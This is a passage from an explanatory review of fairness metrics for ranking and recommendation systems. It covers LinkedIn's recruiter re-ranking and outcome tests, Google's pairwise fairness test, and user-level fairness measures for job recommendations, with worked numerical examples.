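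The live test ran for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. Half of them, chosen at random, got re-ranked results, and the rest kept the old ranking.

| | Old ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| InMails sent | – | No significant change |
| InMails accepted | – | No significant change |

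A MinSkew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77 per cent of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99 per cent. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide.

The improvement in the first two rows shows that the program worked, but not that its target was a good one. A search counts as representative if both genders have their minimum at every cut-off, which is the rule the program enforces. The InMail figures are more informative, because recruiters could have lost interest in the new lists and apparently didn't. However, those figures are totals, and the published results don't show whether women received more messages, which was presumably the reason for moving them up the lists.

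### Comparing outcomes just above the cut-off

A list can match its target even if the scores behind it are wrong. The most qualified candidates may also have a different gender mix from the pool, so a gap in shares doesn't prove that the algorithm is biased. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) therefore start instead from the principle of equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates. They base their metric on the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957 for detecting discrimination by people.

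If an employer holds women to a higher standard than men, the women who were only just hired should do better at the job than the men who were only just hired. An auditor can check this without knowing everything the employer knew about the candidates.

Comparing the average performance of all hired women and men would be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, an employer hires everyone with at least a 60 per cent chance of success. The four people hired from one group have chances of 60, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, an average of 75. The twelve hired from the other group average 78 because more of them are highly qualified. The averages differ although the standard is the same, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Comparing the least qualified people hired from each group correctly shows the same standard, because both have a 60 per cent chance.

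Yu and Saint-Jacques applied the test to InstaJob, an algorithm that notifies LinkedIn members about newly posted jobs. A member gets a notification if the algorithm's score is above a threshold. The outcome *Y* is 0 if the member doesn't apply, 1 if the member applies and gets attention from a recruiter, and a secret value in between if the member applies without getting attention. The researchers divided the notified members into ten equal groups by score. On the lowest of these, the marginal decile, they fitted a regression:

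*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × male + β₂ × unknown gender + γ × score + error

"Male" is 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, and "unknown gender" works the same way. The regression includes the score because scores vary even within one decile. The coefficient β₁ is the average difference in outcome between men and women with the same score. If it is zero, both faced the same standard. If it is positive, the algorithm underrated the men, and some men who got no notification were probably better matches than some women who did.

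For InstaJob, β₁ was positive, so the algorithm had underrated men. In a simulation that corrected the scores and kept the number of notifications constant, men received a larger share of them and the total outcome rose by almost 1 per cent.

The second algorithm, People You May Know, ranks possible new contacts. Every place in a ranking is a separate opportunity, so the researchers ran the regression for all ten score deciles. Women did better than men with similar scores, so the algorithm had underrated women. The paper reports that a corrected ranking would move men up, which contradicts this finding and is probably a mistake. LinkedIn withheld the size of both gaps. Both algorithms were old versions, and neither was the candidate search in Recruiter.

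Some ranking models produce scores that are comparable only within one list, so people with the same score can't be pooled across searches. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, solve this by comparing people in adjacent places. If the ranking is unbiased, people in one place should on average do at least as well as those in the next place down, whichever groups they belong to. To check the method, the researchers turned InstaJob's scores for about 193,000 jobs into ranked lists. When a man was directly below a woman, he had the better outcome on average at all ten pairs of places, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. When a woman was directly below a man, the man still did better. Using the scores directly gave the same answer, so the method worked in this case.

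### What the outcome test assumes

The most important assumption is that outcomes reflect people's suitability. If recruiters overlook good applications from women, women's outcomes fall, and an algorithm that rates women correctly will seem to overrate them. Women may also choose not to apply for jobs they could do. Either could have contributed to the InstaJob result.

Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this because they want to measure only the bias that the algorithm adds. They classify the rest as human bias, which better scores can't correct, and suggest changing the product to address it. For example, the site could tell job seekers when they are among the top 10 per cent of applicants. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but a recommender that accurately predicts the choices of prejudiced recruiters will pass the test and help carry out their preferences.

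The test also needs enough people near the threshold to give a reliable average. The outcomes of people below the threshold are usually unknown, since they never got the notification. In a ranking, an auditor first has to correct the outcomes for the attention each position gets. Roth and colleagues' comparison of neighbours can also miss a small bias. If women are usually 5 points better than the men directly below them, a bias of 2 points in the women's favour may only reduce the difference to 3 points.

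### A list that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose 20 candidates match a search, 12 men and 8 women, so the target for women is 40 per cent. The recruiter will contact the top ten. The candidates differ in how likely they are to send a positive reply:

| Chance of a positive reply | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 |

If the scores are accurate, sorting by score gives a top ten with eight men and two women. DetGreedy would choose six men and four women.

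| | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the top ten | 2 | 4 |
| MinSkew@10 | −0.69, fails | 0, passes |
| Lowest chance among the chosen men | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest chance among the chosen women | 60% | 40% |
| Outcome test on the top ten | Passes | Fails |
| Expected positive replies | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Passing the share test doesn't guarantee that women are treated well, either. If the women were the better candidates, a list with exactly four of them could leave out women with an 80 per cent chance and include men with a 60 per cent chance.

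Which list is fairer depends on why fewer women would reply. If they are less interested in the job, sorting by score seems reasonable. If they are as suitable as the men but have had worse experiences with recruiters, sorting by score ranks them lower because of those experiences, even though the scores are accurate.

The later outcome test would not have detected the problem that first led LinkedIn to correct its results. If men really are more likely to answer recruiters, an algorithm that ranks people by their likelihood of answering can put men higher and still pass the test.

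### Equal treatment and product equity

LinkedIn's solution was to handle equal treatment and equal results separately. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, summarise the framework as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Engineers are responsible for making the algorithm treat people equally. Product teams, who know more about the context, decide whether to also aim for more equal results.

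The framework's default measure of equal treatment is predictive parity when an algorithm allocates scarce opportunities, as Recruiter search does. Predictive parity requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. It applies the principle behind the outcome test to all scores. (Other writers use the name for equal precision, which requires that the same share of selected people succeed in each group. That measure suffers from infra-marginality.) When nothing scarce is at stake, as when members look at job recommendations, each group should instead get at least a minimum quality of service.

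The paper's example is a search that returns 80 men and 20 women. If 20 per cent of qualified people are women, equal treatment leaves the list as it is. A product team might still want to change what recruiters see, for instance by hiding names and photos. LinkedIn also introduced "diversity nudges", which Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, describes as notifications that show recruiters the gender ratio of an unbalanced search. They also suggest skills, locations and companies to add to the search. Following these suggestions changes the pool itself, whereas re-ranking to match the pool can't raise the share of women in the whole list above 20 per cent.

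Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues illustrate equal treatment with People Also Viewed, which recommends other profiles to someone looking at a member's profile. Its model scored women too low, with a predictive parity gap of 13.3 per cent. The team first tried to close the gap without using gender, but adding a large set of other features only reduced it to 13.1 per cent. Adjusting the scores separately for women and men removed the gap on recorded data. In a live test, the adjusted version reduced the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2 per cent.

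Higher scores for women let more people see their profiles, which could have led to harassment. The team therefore checked how women responded to connection requests. Women accepted 23.4 per cent of requests under the new version, compared with 20.3 per cent under the old one, and reported slightly fewer as unwanted. The team treats these comparisons as a rough guide, because both versions could recommend the same woman. The case also shows that treating groups equally by this definition can require the algorithm to use gender.

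The paper acknowledges that predictive parity may preserve existing inequalities. If members of a group have rarely used the platform, the model has little evidence that they would do well and gives them low scores, which creates a feedback loop. The paper proposes showing more of these people in a small part of all sessions, say 5 per cent, to find out whether the scores were too low.

### What became of the share metric

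Predictive parity became the default for the algorithm's scores, but LinkedIn's papers don't describe it as replacing the share metric. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues mention the re-ranking in Recruiter as an example of an intervention for equitable outcomes. Four years earlier, Geyik and colleagues had presented the re-ranking's target as a form of equal opportunity. LinkedIn kept the formula but reclassified it under equitable outcomes.

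The two metrics can be used together because they apply to different stages. A team can check the scores for predictive parity and then re-rank the candidates to match the pool, as in the example with six men and four women. However, none of the LinkedIn papers discussed here reports a predictive parity result for Recruiter search, and the 2023 paper doesn't state whether the re-ranking was still in use.

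The most recent evidence comes from *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), for which Behzad, Devic and colleagues ran 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these inferences matched hand labels in 95 per cent of cases. Average MinSkew was −0.360 for the top 25 and −0.213 for the top 100, so the worse-off gender had about 70 per cent of its target share in the top 25 and 81 per cent in the top 100. Both averages are far below the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported for 2018. In the searches with the most complete data, the worse-off gender was women.

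Chance explains part of the difference. In a large, randomly shuffled pool that is 40 per cent women, MinSkew averages about −0.19 for the top 25 and −0.09 for the top 100, because one gender nearly always falls below its share of the pool. Behzad and colleagues also compared real searches with shuffled lists. Women's average Skew in the top 25 was −0.105 in the shuffled lists, −0.253 in real searches for broad job titles and −0.144 in real searches for specific vacancies. For the specific vacancies, the evidence that the ranking itself disadvantages women is therefore fairly weak. But a working DetGreedy would also have removed most of the random variation, so the results suggest that it wasn't having the effect LinkedIn reported.

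Because the gaps shrink further down the lists, the researchers conclude that LinkedIn probably still re-ranks by demographic group. This doesn't follow, since the gaps shrink in any ranking as the list grows to include the whole pool, where each group has exactly its share.

LinkedIn may have stopped or changed the re-ranking, but other explanations are possible because the audit was limited. The researchers used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides the details of candidates more than three connections away from the searcher. LinkedIn may have balanced a pool that included these candidates. For the broad job titles, the researchers saw only the first 200 results, so they had to estimate the gender mix of the rest.

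They also repeated searches over five days and found a difference that Skew doesn't capture, because Skew is calculated for one list at a time. Women in the top 25 on the first day were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to be missing from it on a later day. The difference was about 4 points for the top 50 and disappeared for the top 75. An outsider can't tell whether these women had found jobs or the algorithm had moved them down, but LinkedIn could check this in its own records. It could also repeat the comparison from 2018 by publishing MinSkew for the same searches with and without re-ranking.

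## Google's pairwise test: adapting a classification metric to ranking

Unlike LinkedIn, which took its outcome test from economics, researchers at Google adapted a fairness test for classifiers to rankings. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe the new metric in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* and apply it to one of the company's large recommender systems, which they don't name. They were worried about under-ranking. For example, if a social network ranks posts by one demographic group too low, fewer of the people who would have liked those posts see them.

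### From single decisions to pairs

The test for classifiers, equality of opportunity, was proposed by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for yes/no decisions such as loans. Among the people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group should get one. If 100 women and 200 men would repay, and the bank lends to 80 of those women, it should lend to 160 of those men. The test does not restrict lending to people who would default. A perfectly accurate bank always passes, because it lends to everyone who would repay. A bank that uses a credit score can pass by setting a separate threshold for each group.

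A ranking has no such threshold. An item with a 60 per cent chance of a click may be at the top or bottom of the list, depending on the other items' scores. One solution is to count every recommended item as a yes. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) does this when it defines opportunity as the share of a group's relevant items that the system recommends. But a team rarely knows which unseen items the user would have liked.

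Beutel and colleagues compare two items at a time. They take pairs in which a user clicked on one item and not the other, and check which of the two the system scores higher:

Pairwise accuracy = share of pairs in which the clicked item has the higher score

The system is fair if this share is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. Because relying on clicks alone would favor clickbait, the researchers compare only clicked items that led to the same level of engagement, such as time spent or a purchase.

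### Comparisons within and between groups

One accuracy figure per group can hide a serious problem. In the paper's example, a list contains three items from group A and three from group B. In one case, the order is A, A, B, A, B, B and the user clicks on the last A. In another, the order is A, A, A, B, B, B and the user clicks on the first B. Both times, the clicked item is above two of the five others, so the accuracy is 40 per cent. But in the second list, every item from A is above the clicked item from B.

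The researchers therefore calculate accuracy separately for pairs from the same group and for mixed pairs. The table shows why this matters, using eight pairs from a system that scores every item from group B too low by 0.2.

| Clicked item | Other item | Correct order? | Correct after adding 0.2 to B's scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.6 | A, 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| A, 0.3 | A, 0.5 | No | No |
| B, 0.4 | B, 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
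| B, 0.1 | B, 0.3 | No | No |
| A, 0.6 | B, 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| A, 0.4 | B, 0.3 | Yes | No |
| B, 0.4 | A, 0.5 | No | Yes |
| B, 0.3 | A, 0.6 | No | No |

The system gets half the pairs right within each group, so it passes. In the mixed pairs, it is right every time the user clicked on A and wrong every time the user clicked on B. Lowering all of B's scores by the same amount can't change the order within B, so the first four rows don't show the error. Correcting the scores makes all the accuracies 50 per cent. The system still gets four of the eight pairs right, so a team that looked only at total accuracy would see no difference.

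Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a similar comparison between groups for risk scores. In predictions of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest, this comparison revealed disparities that weren't evident from accuracy within each group.

### Why the pairs have to be random

Clicks in ordinary logs partly reflect past rankings, which distorts pairwise accuracy. Suppose users like the items from A and B equally, and the system puts A's item first in 80 per cent of mixed pairs. If position didn't affect clicks, the accuracy would be 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. But if the higher item gets 70 per cent of the clicks just because it is higher, the accuracy measured from the logs would be 90 per cent for A and 37 per cent for B. B's measured accuracy is almost double its true value because B's items get more clicks when the system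 puts them first. The logs also miss relevant items that ranked too low for anyone to see.

Google therefore ran an experiment on a small percentage of requests. The system picked two of the retrieved items at random and showed them in places 2 and 3, in random order so that each was equally likely to get the better place. Most pairs got no click, but when a user clicked on one of the items, the team recorded the pair, the click and the engagement that followed. The team could then check which item a model would have ranked higher, even if no user had seen that model's rankings yet.

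The drawback of this method is that some users get two random items near the top of their list. The method also tests only the ranking stage, and Beutel and colleagues assume that retrieval is "in some sense" fair.

### The gap and the training penalty

The team compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2 per cent of all items, with the rest. It published only ratios, so an advantage of 35.6 per cent, for instance, could mean accuracies of 80 and 59 per cent or of 60 and 44 per cent.

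| Pairs compared | Advantage of other items, old model | Advantage with the training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Pairs from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The gap is much smaller for all pairs than for mixed pairs, probably because the subgroup is so small. When a user clicks on an item from outside the subgroup, the other item in the pair is usually from outside it too, so the advantage those items have in mixed pairs barely affects the overall figure. A team that calculated only the overall figure might have decided that the problem was minor.

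The gap within groups has a less troubling explanation. Items in the subgroup are more alike, so it is harder to predict which one a user will choose. When the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference. They decided to work on the mixed pairs after seeing these results.

Re-ranking the finished list, as LinkedIn did, wasn't possible because Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items. The team instead changed how the model learns, which requires group labels only for the training pairs. It added a penalty to the usual objective:

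Training objective = prediction error + |correlation between *M* and *G*|

For each mixed pair, *M* is the clicked item's score minus the other item's score. *G* is 1 if the clicked item is from the subgroup and −1 if it isn't. In the example's mixed pairs, *M* is 0.3 and 0.1 when the user clicked on A, and −0.1 and −0.3 when the user clicked on B, so the penalty is 0.89. After the correction to B's scores, *M* is 0.1 and −0.1 for both groups, and the penalty is zero.

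The researchers acknowledge that a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. If *M* were 0.1 and 0.1 for A but 0.4 and −0.2 for B, the averages would be equal and the penalty zero, but accuracy would be 100 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. In the experiment, however, the penalty nearly closed the gap, even on random pairs that the team had kept out of training.

One drawback was that accuracy for items outside the subgroup fell in mixed pairs, to about the level these items already had when compared with each other. Overall engagement didn't change in most live tests, which Beutel and colleagues find reassuring. But this is weak evidence that users lost nothing, because the subgroup is so small that recommendations could get noticeably worse for the users who see more of its items without affecting total engagement.

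### Equal accuracy can require unequal exposure

The researchers also measured how often the model ranked a subgroup item above another item, whether or not the user wanted it. The old model did this about as often as users chose the subgroup item, and the new model did it considerably more often. If exposure should be proportional to relevance, the old model was close to fair and the new one favoured the subgroup, whereas the pairwise test rates the new model as fairer.

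The tests conflict because the model can't perfectly predict which item each user wants. Suppose users choose the subgroup item in 30 per cent of mixed pairs, and the model can't predict which pairs these are. If it puts the subgroup item first in a random 30 per cent of pairs, its accuracy is 30 per cent when the user wants the subgroup item and 70 per cent when the user wants the other. To make these equal, it has to put the subgroup item first half the time. A perfect model would put the subgroup item first only in the 30 per cent of pairs where the user wants it, and would pass both tests.

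Beutel and colleagues consider the extra exposure a reasonable trade-off and hope that more accurate models will reduce it. The extra exposure mainly helps users who want subgroup items and would otherwise have to scroll past other items to find them, while everyone else sees more items they don't want.

LinkedIn's predictive parity can conflict with the pairwise test in the same way. A model that gives every item its group's average click rate as a score satisfies predictive parity, since the scores match the outcomes in both groups. But it ranks every item from the less popular group below every item from the other, so its accuracy in mixed pairs is 100 per cent for the more popular group and zero for the less popular one.

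Another limitation is that the metric has no position discount, as Raj and Ekstrand (2020) note in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*. Suppose that in lists of 20, the clicked items from A are always in place 10, while those from B are in place 1 half the time and place 19 the other half. A and B have the same average position and the same pairwise accuracy, but under the logarithmic discount B's items get about twice as much attention.

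Raj and Ekstrand also found the metric hard to calculate without access to the system, because it depends on how the system orders all the items, not just those in the published list. For book recommendations, they ran the models themselves and scored 10,000 unrated books for each test item. For a set of academic search systems, they had only the final lists and had to leave the metric out.

### When clicks are biased

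Random placement removes the effect of position on clicks but not the effect of prejudice, a weakness the pairwise test shares with LinkedIn's outcome test. People may also be worse at comparing items from different groups than items from the same group. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a video site where sports fans rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking shows. Each may judge their own subject well, but few people can reliably say whether a sports video is better than a cooking show. The paper suggests either testing accuracy only within groups, or ignoring the ratings and requiring that each group's item come first equally often. The first option would miss the error in the example with eight pairs, and the second ignores what users want. According to *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher,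 Lutz and colleagues, 2022), the second option also applies only when the system ranks all the candidates, so it can't be used on a list that retrieval has already shortened.

In a more recent study, included in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner examine ways to correct bias in rankings built from people's judgements of pairs. Bias can enter through the judgements and through the choice of whom to compare. Some methods that take group membership into account reduced the bias and made the rankings more accurate. This suggests that a fairness correction can appear to reduce accuracy only because the team measures accuracy against biased clicks.

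### Different users, several models and more groups

Each pair comes from one user, but the metric averages over everyone, and the two groups may appeal to different people. In this example, the system ranks items better for frequent users than for casual ones:

| Clicked item from | Accuracy, frequent users | Accuracy, casual users | Share of clicks from frequent users | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
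| A | 80% | 50% | 90% | 77% |
| B | 85% | 55% | 30% | 64% |

B does better with both kinds of user but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) reports such a reversal in a real recommender. One group's relevant items had less exposure overall, but more when the researchers compared similar users and requests.

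Prost and colleagues couldn't compare the groups for each user directly, because a random experiment reveals at most one relevant item per user. They instead reweighted the data so that both groups had the same mix of users. In simulations, this estimate of the average gap per user was off by 0.9 percentage points on average, while the unadjusted gap was off by 4.0. The adjustment isn't always appropriate, because if the system serves B's audience badly, B's providers lose exposure and the adjusted figure omits that loss.

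Many recommenders also multiply the predictions of several models, and fair models can combine into an unfair ranking. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) describe two models that each have 50 per cent accuracy for both groups. The first model scores two clicked items from group A at 1 and 4, and the second scores them at 4 and 1, so both products are 4. The first model scores two unclicked items from group B at 2 and 3, and the second scores them at 3 and 2, so both products are 6. The combined ranking therefore puts the unclicked B items above the clicked A items. It is wrong every time the user clicked on an item from A, while accuracy for B stays at 50 per cent.

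The combination worked better on real data. Wang and colleagues studied a production system with one model for clicks and two for satisfaction. Its accuracy in mixed pairs was 58.6 per cent for one group and 74.1 per cent for the other. Applying a fairness penalty to only one model left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points, but applying it separately to all three reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

Narasimhan and colleagues extend the metric to more than two groups and to attributes such as age. For age, they compare pairs in which the user preferred the older candidate with pairs in which the user preferred the younger. They also criticise Google's original penalty because it doesn't let a team control how much accuracy to trade for fairness. Their method makes the model as accurate as possible while keeping the gap below a chosen limit.

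Researchers have since used pairs to test language models that rank search results. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes a study in which a model judges the relevance of two items, one from a protected group and one from outside it. The groups are based on gender or location. Researchers can assemble such pairs from an existing dataset without experimenting on users, but the results then depend on its relevance labels.

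## Job recommendation: are different users served equally well?

Google's pairwise test checks whether items from some groups rank too low, but job recommendations can also be unfair to the job seekers who receive them. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, warn that these recommendations could widen the gender pay gap if well-paid jobs appear mainly in men's lists. Most metrics of fairness to users measure the quality of each list rather than the salaries in it.

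### Ranking quality by group and by user

The usual measure of a list's quality is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It multiplies each item's relevance by the logarithmic position discount, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest possible sum. Suppose a list of five jobs contains the two that a user would apply for, in places 2 and 4. These places have weights of 0.63 and 0.43, which add up to 1.06. With the two jobs in places 1 and 2, the sum would have been 1.63, so the nDCG is 1.06/1.63, or 0.65. Scores range from 0 for a list with no suitable jobs to 1 for a perfect list.

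A team can then compare the average nDCG of groups, look only at the worst-served group, or measure the spread across individual users, such as with the standard deviation. The table shows the nDCG of eight job seekers, two in each combination of gender and age.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.5 |
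| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between women and men is zero, and so is the gap between the age groups. But younger women and older men average 0.8, while older women and younger men average 0.2. The standard deviation across all eight people is 0.32.

If everyone's nDCG fell to 0.1, all the gaps and the standard deviation would be zero, although nobody would have gained. This is an extreme case of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off worse off. Levelling down doesn't raise the worst-served group's score, which rises only if that group gets better recommendations.

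A change can also close a gap between groups and still harm many people. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) compares two standard recommendation algorithms. It reports that the second was better on average and closed a gap between women and men, mostly by improving women's recommendations, but gave about 30 per cent of users worse recommendations.

Even equal nDCG for all users wouldn't show that the recommended jobs are equally good. In recorded data, a job usually counts as relevant if the user applied for it. If women applied for badly paid jobs because the site showed them little else, recommending more such jobs can give them a high nDCG and leave the pay gap unchanged.

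### From single models to hiring outcomes

Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, propose measuring the fairness of a whole system by what users finally gain from it, which on a job site means getting hired. The paper, mostly by LinkedIn researchers, describes a common design. After retrieval, separate models predict whether the user will view, click on or apply for each job. The last stage adds up the predictions with fixed weights and recommends the job with the highest total:

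Score of a job = Σ weight × predicted chance of each action

The framework calculates the job's value to the user in a similar way, but with the user's real actions and with weights that reflect what the user's group cares about.

A system built from fair models can still be unfair if the site's weights suit one group better than another. Suppose the models are perfectly accurate for everyone. Group A mainly wants interesting jobs to look at, so its weights are 0.7 for a click and 0.3 for an application. Group B mainly wants jobs worth applying for, so its weights are 0.2 for a click and 0.8 for an application.

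| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Job 2 | 30% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.38 |

With A's weights, the site recommends job 1 to everybody, although job 2 is better for B. If it uses B's weights instead, everybody gets job 2, which almost eliminates the gap, but A loses 44 per cent of the value. Separate weights would give each group its better job. Hsu and colleagues assume that a site will avoid this because of concerns about disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. A single set of weights chosen to maximise the total value will tend to suit the majority.

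A's 0.59 and B's 0.38 may not be comparable, because each group's value has its own scale. Counting hires avoids this problem, which is a good reason to do so where a site has the data.

The framework looks for the cause of a gap by separating users whose profiles are common in both groups from the rest. If the site works best for construction workers, men may do better on average because more of them work in construction. If women and men with the same profile get recommendations of different value, the weights are a more likely cause.

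Retrieval can also cause a gap. Hsu and colleagues present a theorem that if retrieval finds worse jobs for one group, a gap of at least a certain size will remain, even with perfect models and weights. This minimum doesn't always hold, because the proof treats two upper limits as exact values and the paper's measure of retrieval quality counts all actions equally. For people who care mostly about applications, a set of jobs with a lower score on this measure may be better. The practical warning is still sound, because no later stage can recommend a job that retrieval has dropped.

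Engineers can check a click model on recorded data by comparing its predictions with what users clicked on. This doesn't work for the weights or for retrieval, because changing them changes which jobs people see, and the records don't show how people would have reacted to jobs they never saw. Changes to either need A/B tests, where randomly chosen users get a new version and others keep the old one. To reduce the number of trials, Hsu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate how the outcome depends on the weights and picks a promising set to try next. Their version searches for the best trade-offs between total value and equality between groups.

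The researchers tested this method in simulations, using artificial data and data on films, clothing and electronics, but not on job seekers. One group had 80 per cent of users and the other had 20, and the researchers invented the groups' different preferences. The models were about equally accurate for both groups. For clothing and electronics, the researchers also reversed one of the two outcomes so that the two would conflict. On all four datasets, the method produced more equal results than random weights or a search for the highest total value. Its average value on the electronics data was slightly lower than with random weights. The method can find fairer weights when groups want different things, but the size of this problem on a real job site remains unknown.

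### Do group scores predict individual ones?

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, studied how closely fairness between groups matches fairness between individuals. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as recommenders, using data on job applications, film ratings and music listening. They gave each model two prompts containing the user's history, one of which also included personal attributes, such as gender and age for films or degree and work experience for jobs. Adding these attributes usually made little difference.

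The researchers calculated ten group metrics and three individual metrics from the quality of each user's top ten recommendations. The Gini index, which measures inequality, works for both groups and individuals. It is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when one person or group has nearly everything. The table shows the results for one model, GLM-4-9B, without personal attributes in the prompt. Each group is a combination of three attributes.

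| | Users tested | Groups | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Music | 16,611 | 29 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The film recommendations look fairly equal between groups but very unequal between individuals. Some of this difference is unavoidable because group averages even out individual luck. A user whose list just misses the one film they go on to watch scores zero, which isn't necessarily unfair. But inequality within groups stayed almost as high as inequality across all users, even when the researchers grouped users by more attributes, so the group scores missed most of the variation.

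The job results are much less informative. Even the best model recommended a suitable job to only 6.5 per cent of users, or about 34 people, and half the groups had seven members or fewer. Many job titles in the data were very specific, sometimes including the salary, which makes them hard for a language model to predict.

To test whether individual and group fairness metrics could replace each other, the researchers ranked the eight combinations of model and prompt from fairest to least fair by each metric. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order, and treated two metrics as equivalent if τ was at least 0.9. No individual metric reached 0.9 with any group metric on all three datasets.

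The Gini index did rank the same model fairest for both groups and individuals each time. However, it divides by the average score, so more accurate models tend to look fairer. The top-ranked model always had the highest nDCG or tied for it, so the agreement may reflect accuracy more than fairness.

### Comparing similar users

A large spread between individuals may also have a good explanation. Someone who has applied for three unrelated jobs is harder to serve than someone with a long and consistent history. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, therefore propose pairwise user unfairness (PUF), which gives more weight to gaps between similar users:

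PUF = average over all pairs of users of (similarity × difference in recommendation quality)

Both factors range from 0 to 1, and similarity comes from the overlap between users' past choices. Suppose two nurses have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to a welder. If one nurse has an nDCG of 0.9 and the other two people have 0.3, PUF is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0)/3, or 0.18. If both nurses have 0.9 and only the welder has 0.3, PUF is 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.28 in both cases. (The formula printed in the paper counts each pair twice, which would double the PUF scores.)

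An older metric, UF, also uses similarity between users, but it compares the items that similar users receive. If two similar nurses receive different job lists, UF can count this as unfair even if both are happy with their lists.

The researchers tested PUF with seven recommenders on four datasets of music, videos and films. In one experiment, they started with good recommendations for everyone, then replaced them with irrelevant items for 10 per cent more of the users at each step. Unfairness should be highest when half the users have good recommendations, and both PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini index kept rising as more users got bad recommendations, and UF hardly changed. When the researchers varied how similar the users were, PUF changed but the standard deviation didn't.

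PUF also has weaknesses. On the video data, no recommender scored above 0.0003, because few users had much in common. A score near zero can therefore mean either that similar users get equally good lists or that hardly any users are similar. Dividing by the total similarity instead of the number of pairs would help, and would give 0.54 and 0.12 in the example with the nurses. Another weakness is that the least accurate recommender on the video data got the fairest PUF score, although it found a suitable video for only 4 per cent of users.

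The choice of similarity measure may be the biggest problem for job recommendation. If a site has mostly shown nursing jobs to women and engineering jobs to men, a woman and a man with the same qualifications may have very different histories. PUF would then give little weight to a gap between them.

### Searching for the worst-served group

Individual metrics don't show who gets the bad recommendations. Comparing groups defined by combinations of attributes can, but the number of groups grows quickly, and practitioners complain of having to check thousands of them. In a widely used film dataset, two genders, seven age bands and 21 occupations make 294 groups.

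Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FAIRREC*, describe a tool that searches such combinations for the largest gap between two groups. It uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method inspired by flocks of birds:

1. The tool creates two swarms of points, where each point represents a group, such as 30-year-old male doctors. It places more points where there are more users.
2. It calculates the average recommendation quality for each point's group and stores the result to avoid repeating the calculation.
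3. Each point moves towards the best results found so far, with some random movement so that it doesn't get stuck. One swarm looks for the best-served group and the other for the worst-served.
4. After a set number of rounds, the tool reports both groups and the gap between them.

In the 2023 tests, FairRec found gaps about 95 per cent as large as those found by an exhaustive search, in roughly an eighth to half of the time. For one recommender on a music dataset with 260,000 users and 53,058 possible groups, FairRec took 35 minutes and the exhaustive search took four and a half hours.

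Adding attributes made the gaps much larger. For one film recommender, Guo and colleagues found a gap in pairwise accuracy of 0.2 percentage points between women and men, 3 points between combinations of gender and age, and 25 points after they added occupation. But very small groups account for much of the 25-point gap. In a search that skipped groups with less than 1 per cent of users, or about 60 people, the gap was only 7 points.

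Small groups can produce large gaps by chance. Suppose a site has 30 groups of ten users, and every user has a 50 per cent chance of getting a good list. Even though the site treats all the groups the same, the share of users who get a good list will differ by about 62 percentage points, on average, between the best and worst groups. With 1,000 users in each group, the average gap would be about 6 points.

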